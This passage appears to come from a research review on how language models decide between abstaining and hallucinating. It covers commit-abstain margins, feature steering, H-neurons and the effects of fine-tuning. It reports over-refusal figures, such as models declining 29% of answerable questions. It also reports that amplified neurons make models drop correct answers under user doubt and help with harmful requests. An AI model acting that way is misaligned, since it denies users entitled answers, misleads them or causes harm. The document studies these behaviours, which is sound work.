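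Some answers may just be easier to invent. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models about 200 made-up subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. Using real examples, they fitted a simple map for each relation from the subject's internal vector s to the answer's vector o:

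ô = Ws + b

Lu and colleagues scored the map on examples it hadn't seen, by how much closer in direction ô was to o than s was. The relation for constellations scored 0.92 and the one for chief executives scored 0.62. The models invented answers more often for relations with higher scores, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The researchers suggest that such a map can supply a plausible answer for any subject, even one the model has never encountered. Their evidence is correlational, and they can't fully separate this explanation from the simpler one that some questions have only a few likely answers.

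Under either explanation, a model can hallucinate even if recognition doesn't misfire. In the made-up calculation for Batkin, the apology had a logit of 7 and the guessed sport had 3. A guess with a logit of 8 would beat the apology even with the "can't answer" pathway fully active. So an invented answer alone doesn't show that recognition suppressed anything.

### Looking for the peak

Brzezinka reports figures for Gemma 4 12B, which gave five replies about each of 240 real Polish entities of varying popularity and 80 invented ones. It abstained in 44% of replies about the real entities and 62% of those about the invented ones. It answered about 149 of the real entities and was mostly right on only 13 of them. As a rough estimate, these figures imply that about half of all replies about real entities were false, compared with 38% for the invented ones.

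The averages fit the prediction, but abstention varied widely by type of entity. The model abstained in 52–64% of replies about real people, depending on their occupation, but in only 3% of replies about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies. In an earlier set of athletes, the model abstained more often on obscure real athletes (81%) than on invented ones (64%), the opposite of the prediction, though each group had only 42 names. Among the well-known athletes, a familiarity score from the model's activations did predict which ones it would decline to describe, with an AUROC of 0.955.

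Results from newer and larger models are mixed. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 entities in three popularity groups. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of statements that were correct fell from 69% in the least popular group to 62% in the most popular, even though the model recalled more of the facts about popular entities. Recognition could have caused this drop, or the model may have attempted more obscure details about popular entities. The share rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2 and changed little for Llama 4 Scout.

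Errors seem to be less common when a candidate answer is very famous. Each question in *Scientist QA*, a set from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), has one correct and one incorrect candidate. One GPT setting made errors on 5.1% of questions when at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame, and on 10.9% otherwise. All eight settings that used only the candidates' names showed the same pattern.

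In the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025), models accepted non-existent entities least often when the associated places had a middling frequency, and more often when the places were rare or very common. This looks like a dip rather than a peak, but it is at most indirect evidence against the hypothesis, because being familiar with a place is different from being familiar with an invented entity linked to it.

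All these comparisons vary both how familiar the name is and what the model knows. Che and Li's alias test kept the entity fixed, so the facts in the training data were the same for both names. But the rare alias also made those facts harder to retrieve, and the test measured accuracy instead of abstention.

Steering comes closer to holding knowledge fixed. When Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 towards "familiar", the model gained no new facts about obscure athletes, but it invented biographies for them instead of abstaining. This is good evidence that a familiarity signal can cause the second step of the hypothesis. It doesn't show that a name normally has this effect, because the steering wasn't applied only to the name. A better experiment would train a model on many passages that mention invented people but omit, say, their birthplaces. If the model abstained less on questions about their birthplaces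 as the number of mentions grew, the cause would have to be familiarity without knowledge of the birthplace.

### Errors that need no misfire

If a model hardly ever abstains, a familiar name has almost no abstention to suppress, so recognition can't explain why the model answers. Qwen3-14B, PLLuM-12B and the largest Bielik model never abstained in 1,600 replies each, a quarter of them about invented entities. In the Brzezinka study of athletes, the four Bielik models abstained twice in 2,520 replies. They invented details about famous, obscure and non-existent people alike.

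Other errors may begin with false recognition. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of synthetic names. If the models' recognition features also respond to these names, the rest of the hypothesis could still apply. But a claim to recognise someone could itself be a guess, so it doesn't show that these features responded.

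The hypothesis also doesn't cover slips on facts the model has learned. For example, a model might say Obama was born in Honolulu for most wordings of the question but say Chicago for one. Suppressing abstention would then be correct, because the model has the fact, and the error would come from retrieval. Suppressing the recognition features might still produce an abstention, as it did for Karpathy, so that intervention can't distinguish a slip from a misfire. Asking the question in several different wordings could distinguish them, because a model that lacks the fact should rarely answer correctly under any wording.

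## Whether abstaining or answering is the default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chat layout alone promotes abstention, and the model answers only when recognition features suppress that tendency. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a default refusal circuit. Two papers from autumn 2026 report something closer to the reverse in other models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that ten open models build up a preference for answering through most of their layers, and that the push towards abstaining comes late and is often too weak to overcome it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless a specific signal makes it decline.

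The two accounts suggest different repairs. If abstention is the default, a hallucination about an unfamiliar fact means that recognition fired too easily, and one would try to make recognition stricter. If answering is the default, the model can hallucinate without any misfire, because no signal stopped it, and one would try to strengthen the signal to abstain.

### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues measure a model's preference just before it writes the first token of its reply. They collected 17 tokens that begin abstentions, such as "I" (as in "I don't know"), "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated every other token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is

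Δ(x) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is more likely to start an answer than to abstain. On the Batkin prompt, Haiku's margin was about −9, and boosting the "known answer" features raised it to about +1.7.

The sign of the first-token margin matched whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began like an answer and then abstained.

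The margin also gives a clear way to say what a default is. In this invented example, each of two models has a baseline margin, and a signal about the name changes it:

| Model | Baseline | Signal | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | "Known" adds 5 | +3 | −2 | −2, abstains |
| B | +3 | "Unknown" subtracts 5 | +3 | −2 | +3, answers |

The two models behave identically until someone removes their signals. Without its "known" signal, model A abstains on everything, while model B answers everything without its "unknown" signal. So how often a model abstains doesn't show which default it has. Model B would abstain constantly if its "unknown" signal were sensitive enough, and model A would hardly ever abstain if almost any name activated its "known" signal.

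Logits are sums of contributions from attention heads and MLPs, so the margin is one too:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ collects terms that belong to no head or MLP. To get v_k, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the vector that the component writes into the residual stream by d, the difference between the output vectors of the best answering token and the best abstaining token. They hold the model's final rescaling step fixed.

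Suppose the output vectors are (2, 1) for the answer and (0, 2) for the abstention, so d = (2, −1). An early head that writes (1.5, 0.5) contributes 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the margin. A late MLP that writes (−0.5, 1) contributes −1 − 1 = −2. If nothing else contributes, the margin is 0.5 and the model answers, even though the MLP pushed fairly strongly toward abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues think many hallucinations arise this way.

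### Ten models on unanswerable questions

The study covered ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. It used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable ones have no answer that any model could have learned or found in the text supplied. In KUQ they are about things like unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0 they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue they require several documents, one of which is missing. None of the study's questions resembles the one about Michael Batkin.

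The margin was usually higher for answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still answered 27% of the unanswerable questions overall, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on this error, but the opposite one was about as common. The models declined 29% of the questions that did have answers. These averages, calculated from the published results for each model, show how much the balance depends on the benchmark:

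| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |

On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions and declined 74% of the answerable ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to answer. Small models may misclassify multi-document questions as unanswerable, and so abstain too often on them whatever their default is.

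Some of the errors on KUQ are also debatable. One question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that they could. The benchmark counts this as a hallucination because the question is an open research problem, but the reply seems fairly reasonable.

### Finding the components that matter

To find out which heads and MLPs affect the decision, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each one's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They train only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

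They then continue the training in two separate runs, one with a pressure that pushes every gate open and the other with a pressure that pushes every gate closed. Gates that make no difference to the task open in the first run and close in the second. They label a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open while the pressure is closing the others, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed while the pressure is opening the others.

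Gating every component would take a lot of compute, so the researchers first picked the 72 to 87 most promising ones in each model. They kept a component only if it got the same label in at least eight of ten runs with different random starting points. The resulting circuits contain a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B. About a quarter of the selected components are MLPs. The contributions of these components, plus κ, give the correct sign of the margin for 88% of questions.

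Nguyen and colleagues also added up the contributions layer by layer. For the first 80% of the layers, the total rises in favour of answering, whether the model eventually answers or abstains. When the model correctly abstains, the total then falls sharply. When it wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through and then falls too little for the model to abstain.

This is evidence about the order of events, which doesn't settle whether abstaining or answering is the default. The last layers might subtract a fixed amount from the margin on every prompt unless a recognition signal prevented it, which would make abstention the default even though it arrived last. The early rise may also just be the retrieval of possible answers. In Haiku, the features for sport promote the names of sports on the Batkin prompt too, and the model still abstains.

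### Removing and amplifying the components

If the labels are accurate, removing the abstention-promoting components should produce more answers, and removing the commitment-promoting ones should produce more abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues tested both removals on 1,500 new questions per model.

| Components removed | Abstention became answer | Answer became abstention | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
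| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Both removals produced more answers, and removing the components that supposedly promote answering had by far the larger effect.

Most of this happens because a component's label depends on the difference between its contributions to answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes toward answering or abstaining. Suppose a head contributes 0 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones. It never promotes an answer, but it helps separate the two kinds of question, so training keeps its gate open and it gets the label "commitment-promoting". Removing it raises the margin on unanswerable questions by 3 and turns some abstentions into answers.

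Nguyen and colleagues give the opposite example in an appendix. A component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled "abstention-promoting", even though it always pushes towards answering. The labels therefore sort components by whether they help or hinder the model in telling answerable from unanswerable questions. This weakens the part of the timing argument that says commitment-promoting components are concentrated in earlier layers. The layer-by-layer totals don't use the labels, so they are unaffected.

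Another problem is that the average in the table's first row comes largely from Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, in which 53% and 45% of all decisions changed from abstaining to answering. In the other eight models, the changes in the two directions average 9.2% and 9.5%, so there is almost no overall shift.

The second row is close to the invented example's test of removing the signal. Once a model loses the components that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, its behaviour should show its default, and nine of the ten models moved towards answering, with Gemma 3 4B the exception. But the measure is biased towards answering, because it counts any token outside the list of 17 as the start of an answer, even a random word from a model badly damaged by the removal. Removing random components lowered the AUROC by only 0.07, so the loss of discrimination is probably specific to the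 circuit. A conclusion about defaults would also require checking whether removing random components moves models towards answering.

The results of amplifying the components fit their labels better, though only partly. When Nguyen and colleagues tripled the outputs of the commitment-promoting components, wrongly declined questions fell from 32% to 21% and wrongly answered ones rose from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components had roughly the opposite effect, reducing wrong answers to 20% and raising wrong abstentions to 42%.

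Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the components' outputs by as much as 1,000. Wrong abstentions nearly disappeared when they amplified the commitment-promoting components this much, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones to the same degree returned wrong answers to about their original level in most models. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the wrong-answer rate fell from 34% without amplification to 23% at a factor of 3, then rose to 33% at a factor of 1,000. They conclude that the abstention signals are intrinsically too weak to guarantee an abstention.

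The extreme settings don't support that conclusion. An output multiplied by 1,000 is far larger than everything else in the residual stream, so after the model's rescaling step only its direction is left. The top token for that direction could be almost anything in the vocabulary, and only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so most directions would seem to promote answering. The results at a factor of 3 are more useful, and in them the two groups look about equally strong.

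### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

Kazei asked factual questions that a small model might not be able to answer, which is closer to the Batkin case. The benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the models' training cutoff, 153 about obscure facts from before it, and 488 about later events.

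The obscure questions, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, ensure that not all the old questions are easy. If a benchmark contains only easy old questions and impossible new ones, a probe that only detects whether a question mentions 2025 can seem to detect whether the model knows the answer.

Kazei also checked how much a classifier could predict from the question alone, without access to the model. One baseline used the words of the question. Others used simple properties such as its length, its subject and the year it mentioned, and the one given the most information also used the question's difficulty group. A probe is informative only to the extent that it beats the best baseline.

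The probes in this table read the model's activations just before the reply and predict whether it will abstain or give a wrong answer. The last column leaves out questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Best prediction from the question | Probe | Abstained on post-cutoff failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.0% | 89.4% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.6% | 83.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.6% | 95.8% | 97.5% |

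The Llama probe has the highest accuracy but improves the least on always predicting the model's more common behavior. Llama abstains so often that always predicting an abstention would be right 91.9% of the time.

Qwen abstained 147 times, always on a question about events after the cutoff. It answered every older question and got 156 of them wrong. For instance, it said Theodore Roosevelt was the US president from 1909 to 1913, when it was William Howard Taft. Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, so a recent date, rather than an unfamiliar name, seems to make abstention possible for Qwen.

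The date isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen's activations also distinguish the recent questions it will decline from those it will attempt. Qwen gave wrong answers to 246 of the post-cutoff questions, and among post-cutoff questions the probe still beat the best prediction from the question by 87.0% to 77.4%.

Some of the 147 replies counted as abstentions aren't abstentions. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies, and it accepted the confident false statement "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as an abstention. A second AI grader with access to web search marked 38 of the 147 as wrong answers, so Qwen's true abstention rate is probably lower than the rate in the table.

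### A feature that controls the first word

Kazei then searched the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder for those linked to Qwen's abstentions. Feature 2191 ranked in the top eight on all three measures. It was active on every abstention and on 49% of wrong answers. It promotes the word "As" and its Chinese equivalents, and Qwen typically begins an abstention with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

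To test the feature, Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and added the feature's direction once, at the last token of the prompt. A strength of 200 changed none of the opening words. At 400, 11 of the 30 replies would have begun like an abstention, and at 750 all 30 would have. A strength of 750 is a little under half the length of the residual-stream vector and well below the strengths that Ferrando and colleagues used.

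However, only 30% of the full replies were abstentions. When asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen originally named Luis Llosa. After a similar push along the probe's direction, it began with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Both answers were wrong, as the director was Jacques Audiard.

Kazei got almost the same result without changing the activations. Forcing the reply to begin with "As" produced abstentions on 37% of the questions, and forcing it to begin with "No" did so on 27%. With 30 questions in each test, these figures are indistinguishable from 30%. So the feature seems to affect abstention only by influencing the first word, and the rest of the reply follows from that word. Lindsey and colleagues give Haiku's "can't answer" features a much broader role, though they too measured mostly first tokens.

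Pushing against the probe's direction is more relevant to the default. When Kazei did this on 30 questions that Qwen had declined, up to 77% of the replies became wrong answers. Questions that Qwen had answered correctly were almost unaffected. This is consistent with Qwen answering whenever the abstention signal is missing. But a strong negative push does more than remove the signal and could also overcome a default of abstaining, so the result is suggestive at most. A fairer test would set the signal to the value it has on answered questions.

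### No feature for wrong answers

Kazei's main argument that Qwen answers by default rests on a failed search for a feature that marks wrong answers the way feature 2191 marks abstentions. The best candidate was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, but it responds to talk of winning awards and seems to reflect one of the benchmark's hard topics. Kazei reasons that abstention is a special state with its own marker, while a wrong answer is an ordinary attempt to answer with a fact missing.

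The search could easily have missed something. Its autoencoder came from the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's activations. More importantly, Haiku's circuit wouldn't produce a feature specific to wrong answers either. Its "known answer" features were active both when it answered correctly about Michael Jordan and when it answered incorrectly about Andrej Karpathy, so comparing wrong answers with correct ones would miss them.

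Comparing wrong answers with abstentions would be more likely to reveal features that suppress abstention. When Kazei made this comparison, the top features were active on both correct and wrong answers. Kazei describes them as related to formatting and to attempting an answer. They may do nothing else, but features that suppress abstention would show the same pattern, and nobody has steered these features to test whether they do. The absence of a marker for wrong answers is therefore compatible with either abstaining or answering as the default.

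### Gemma 2 and Llama

Kazei contrasts Qwen with Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and cites Ferrando and colleagues for the claim that Gemma 2 abstains by default. Ferrando and colleagues didn't show this, and their steering and weight-removal results are, if anything, more consistent with a model that answers unless an "unknown" signal stops it.

The rates of abstention don't support the claim either. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined only some of Ferrando and colleagues' questions about unknown entities, and in Kazei's own tests it abstained on just over half of its post-cutoff failures. It abstained at most five times on samples from the trivia set TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. A low rate can't prove that a model answers by default, as the invented example shows, but it does leave little abstention for a default of abstaining to explain.

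One of Kazei's results suggests instead that abstaining is the default. Pushes no larger than the residual stream turned 30–40% of Gemma's wrong answers into abstentions, but pushes of the same size in the opposite direction left at least 26 of 30 abstentions in place. If a single signal along that direction were causing the abstentions, reversing it should have removed more of them. The signal may be spread over several directions, or Gemma may indeed lean towards abstaining on questions about recent events.

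Kazei also groups Llama 3.2 3B with the models that abstain by default, because it declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer. That rate may be largely due to the questions' dates, since the published totals imply that Llama abstained on about 25 of the 57 older questions it failed, or 44%. Llama is clearly more cautious than Qwen on both kinds of question, but a sensitive "unknown" signal would explain that just as well as abstaining by default would.

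The gap between the two models is also large outside ConfabQA. On PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 62.9% of questions and Qwen3-1.7B on 1.7%. Neither model knew many of the answers, so Llama was wrong on roughly a quarter of the questions and Qwen on more than four-fifths. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters abstained on only 1.6%, so size doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is how the developers trained the models to behave as assistants.

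### Equal knowledge, different hallucination rates

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 models from many developers on questions about randomly chosen entities in Wikidata. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. A small language model first checks whether the reply is an abstention. If it isn't, the benchmark compares the reply with a description of the entity and classifies the reply as a match or a hallucination.

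Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave a matching description for exactly the same share of entities but handled the rest very differently.

| Model | Matching description | Hallucination | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

Robertson and colleagues take the equal match rates to mean that the models have equally broad knowledge. This assumes that Llama would have failed on every entity it declined to describe. If it would have described even a few of them correctly, it knows more than Gemma. The automatic check also agreed with human judges only about 79% of the time. Even so, the example shows that a model's hallucination rate can depend almost as much on its willingness to abstain as on what it knows.

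Abstention rates vary widely even within one company:

| Developer | Model | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | 49.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.3% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The two Claude models abstain often, as the circuit in Haiku would suggest. GPT-5 mini also abstains often, but nobody outside OpenAI has traced its circuits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 2 9B have low abstention rates, so it is risky to assume that a mechanism found in one company's model exists in another's.

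### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from using "default" to mean different things. Lindsey and colleagues mean that the chat layout feeds directly into the "can't answer" features in Haiku. Nguyen and colleagues show that contributions in favour of answering build up before contributions against it. Kazei means that Qwen has an identifiable signal for abstaining and none for answering wrongly. All three could be true of the same model. Its early layers could retrieve a possible answer, its "can't answer" features could be active unless recognition suppressed them, and a late feature could turn the outcome into the word "As".

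The questions also differ. An unfamiliar name, a passage that lacks the answer and a date after the cutoff are separate reasons to abstain, and a model may respond differently to each. Qwen seems to abstain in response to dates but hardly ever in response to obscure subjects. In Brzezinka's study, Gemma 4 12B abstained far more often about real people than about real cities. A single default would therefore describe neither model well.

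The format of the prompt also affects whether a model abstains. Haiku guessed a sport for Batkin when Lindsey and colleagues left out the chat layout. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar effect in questions with a fixed set of options. Some models chose "Unknown" when it was available, but got about 66% of the same questions right when it was removed, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always replied that the question was unanswerable.

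The difference between models is real, since Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B received the same PopQA questions in the same format and one abstained more than thirty times as often as the other. The studies don't establish whether the two have opposite defaults or the same default with signals of different strength. The most direct evidence for abstention by default is from Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it comes from a handful of prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B, answering by default is the more natural reading, because the model gave 156 wrong answers about older facts without abstaining once. Gemma 2 2B is probably closer to Qwen than to Haiku.

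## How pretraining and fine-tuning produce the mechanism

To abstain on an unfamiliar name, a model needs a signal that the name is unfamiliar and a connection from that signal to abstention. Training could supply the two at different times. A base model has some use for the signal but little for the connection, because the people who wrote its training text rarely stopped to admit ignorance. There is fairly good evidence that the signal forms during pretraining. Fine-tuning presumably supplies most of the connection, but it is much less clear which examples or rewards create it.

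### Why predicting text could reward recognition

During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Confident mistakes therefore produce a high loss, and a model can avoid some of them by recognizing which names it has learned about.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to predict which of 20 equally common cities a person was born in. Half the names it sees are familiar. The model retrieves one city for each name. This city is right 90% of the time for familiar names and 5% of the time, the same as chance, for unfamiliar ones. The model puts some probability on that city and splits the rest evenly among the other 19.

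| Probability on the retrieved city | Loss, familiar names | Loss, unfamiliar names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.62 | 4.99 | 2.80 |
| Always 47.5% (the best fixed value) | 1.03 | 3.45 | 2.24 |
| 90% if familiar, 5% if not | 0.62 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

Tracking familiarity lowers the average loss by 0.43 compared with the best strategy that ignores it.

The model may not need a separate familiarity feature to spread its prediction across cities when a name is unfamiliar. If retrieval adds very little to any city's logit, the prediction will spread out by itself. A separate feature might still help with other predictions, such as whether a news article will explain who someone is, since articles usually do this for obscure people and rarely for Barack Obama. This account is plausible but unproven, and Tamoyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how next-token prediction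 teaches a model to register what it can recall.

### Evidence from base models

The main evidence for reuse comes from Ferrando and colleagues. They used latents from Gemma 2's base version, which had no training in abstention, to change how often the chat version abstained. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If fine-tuning had instead built a new detector for unfamiliar names, there would be no particular reason to expect the base model's latents to affect abstention.

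The argument is good, but it doesn't show how much of the chat model's ordinary abstention depends on the reused latents. Che and Li found only small effects when they kept the same latents within their normal range. The chat model may therefore rely mostly on other signals, which could have come from pretraining or fine-tuning.

Tamoyan and colleagues studied when a related signal appears during pretraining. They trained probes to predict whether a model would recall a given fact, using Pythia, a family of open base models with copies saved throughout pretraining. They tested the 1.4-billion-parameter model every 5,000 steps up to step 143,000. At the start, the probes did no better than always guessing the more common label. They improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. But the probe on the finished model was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 80.3% for this baseline, so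 the claim of early emergence rests on a gain of less than three percentage points.

The probe's gain over a constant guess was zero in the smallest Pythia model and rose to 12 points in the largest, which Tamoyan and colleagues interpret as a signal that strengthens with size. Part of this increase probably comes from how the gain is measured. Smaller models recall fewer facts, so always guessing "forgotten" is right more often and leaves the probe less room to improve. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common each label is. It was 0.55 for the 70-million-parameter model and between 0.84 and 0.86 for the three larger ones, which looks more like a threshold than a steady rise.

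Other studies of checkpoints saved during training give a rough idea of what a familiarity signal could build on. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) matched features across stages of pretraining and found that the early features mostly detect things like suffixes and irregular plurals. A detector for multi-word names had 8% of its measured effect after one billion tokens and 77% at the last of three stages, after 286 billion, but it responds to names in general and so isn't a familiarity signal. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that four sizes of the open model OLMo-2 all first compared entities using a heuristic based on frequency, which needn't involve a familiarity signal, and soon switched to one based on position.

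### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Pretraining may also be where models acquire the tendency to answer regardless. In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that a tiny set of MLP neurons can predict hallucinations in six chat models. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer itself:

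contribution of a neuron = length of the vector it writes ÷ length of the whole MLP output

Next, they trained a linear probe on these contributions, with a penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) that pushes most of the probe's weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up 0.001% to 0.035% of each model's neurons.

On new trivia questions, the probes were 70–84% accurate at identifying wrong answers, compared with 56–68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. In five of the six models, they also did well on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, their accuracy was 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons. Gao and colleagues don't discuss this result, although the test with invented entities is the closest of their tests to the Michael Batkin case.

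Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 to find out what the neurons do. Amplifying them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading context, drop a correct answer when the user doubted it, and help with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance. The trend wasn't uniform. In Gemma 3 4B, the effect of a doubting user rose and then fell as the factor increased.

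A general push towards giving users what they ask for would compete with abstention, which could help explain why some models answer by default. But the neuron selection compared right answers with wrong ones and left out abstentions. It was designed to find neurons that are active when an answer is false, and these may differ from the neurons that make a model attempt an answer.

Gao and colleagues then applied the chat models' probes, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for every model and dataset, and above 0.86 on trivia questions for the Mistral models. In most of the models, fine-tuning had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons emerge in pretraining and that fine-tuning largely preserves them.

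This supports the view that base models already carry information about when their answers will be wrong. It is weaker evidence about over-compliance, because a base model has no user to comply with. Even if fine-tuning leaves the H-neurons' weights unchanged, it could still alter what they respond to by changing what earlier layers write into the residual stream.

### Different neurons for different questions

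In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They judged each set of ten answers more strictly and selected neurons separately for general trivia, biomedical questions and questions from web searches. The probes worked again, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63 on the three datasets, using between four and nine neurons each.

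The neurons themselves were much less consistent. In the runs Cavus and colleagues used to compare them, trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, trivia and web questions shared one, and biomedical and web questions shared none. Four is still far more than expected by chance, since the model has 348,160 neurons.

The penalty on the probe's weights explains a lot of this. If two neurons carry the same information, a weight of 1 on either one adds the same penalty as 0.5 on each, because |1| = |0.5| + |0.5|. Small accidents in the data then determine which neuron the probe keeps. A penalty on squared weights would favour splitting the weight between the two neurons, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 is less than 1² = 1. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a squared penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed near the top of the ranking. They also found that 19 of the 22 selected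 neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out.

A probe trained on one dataset could still detect wrong answers in the others, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. The signal therefore seems real but spread over many neurons, with each probe selecting only a few of them.

The causal results are weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off the nine trivia neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, which they take as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to hallucination. A drop is also surprising, because removing hallucination neurons might be expected to raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. The grading counted abstentions as wrong, so some of the drop could be extra abstention, but the published figures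 don't separate abstentions from wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues didn't retest over-compliance or the base models, so those findings still rest on the original study.

### How fine-tuning could make the connection

A simple model shows why connecting an existing signal to abstention might be easy. Let u be 1 when an "unfamiliar name" signal is on and 0 when it is off, and let the probability of abstaining be

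p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + wu

Each training example shows the model a reply. If y is 1 for a reply that abstains and 0 for one that answers, a training step of size η makes these changes:

b → b + η(y − p)

w → w + η(y − p)u

Suppose the base model starts with b = −4 and w = 0, so it abstains about 2% of the time on any name. A training example of abstaining on an unfamiliar name raises both b and w by 0.98η. An example of answering about a familiar name lowers b but leaves w unchanged, because u is 0. After enough examples of both kinds, b is low and w is high, so the model abstains only on unfamiliar names, and it has learned to do this through one weight without having to build a detector.

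The same examples would fit the opposite wiring, with a high b and a "known" signal that lowers z, so training data of this kind doesn't necessarily determine whether a model abstains or answers by default.

An example that answers a question about an unfamiliar name has y = 0 and u = 1, so it pushes w down and teaches the model to answer when it doesn't know. Such examples can easily get into ordinary fine-tuning data, because the person or model that wrote the reply may know things that the model in training doesn't.

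Kang and colleagues studied this effect in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, in *MoRFI* (2026), summarise the finding as models learning to mimic the kind of reply paired with unfamiliar examples in training. Training on confident answers to unfamiliar questions should therefore make a model answer such questions more confidently, while training on admissions of ignorance should make it abstain. Also in 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on growing shares of facts it didn't already know, and it hallucinated more.

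### What developers disclose

Developers have published little about how they teach abstention. According to a passage from Google's Gemma 2 report, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, adding training data that encourages refusals improved the model's factuality scores. The passage doesn't explain how Google chose the questions for this data.

Meta has given more detail for Llama 3. According to Kazei, the training included a factuality stage in which Meta tested the model's knowledge, found questions it answered confidently but wrongly, and generated abstentions for it to learn from. Kazei adds that there is nothing comparable in the Qwen3 and Gemma reports. This is too broad, because Gemma 2 was trained on abstention data, though perhaps not data matched to its own mistakes.

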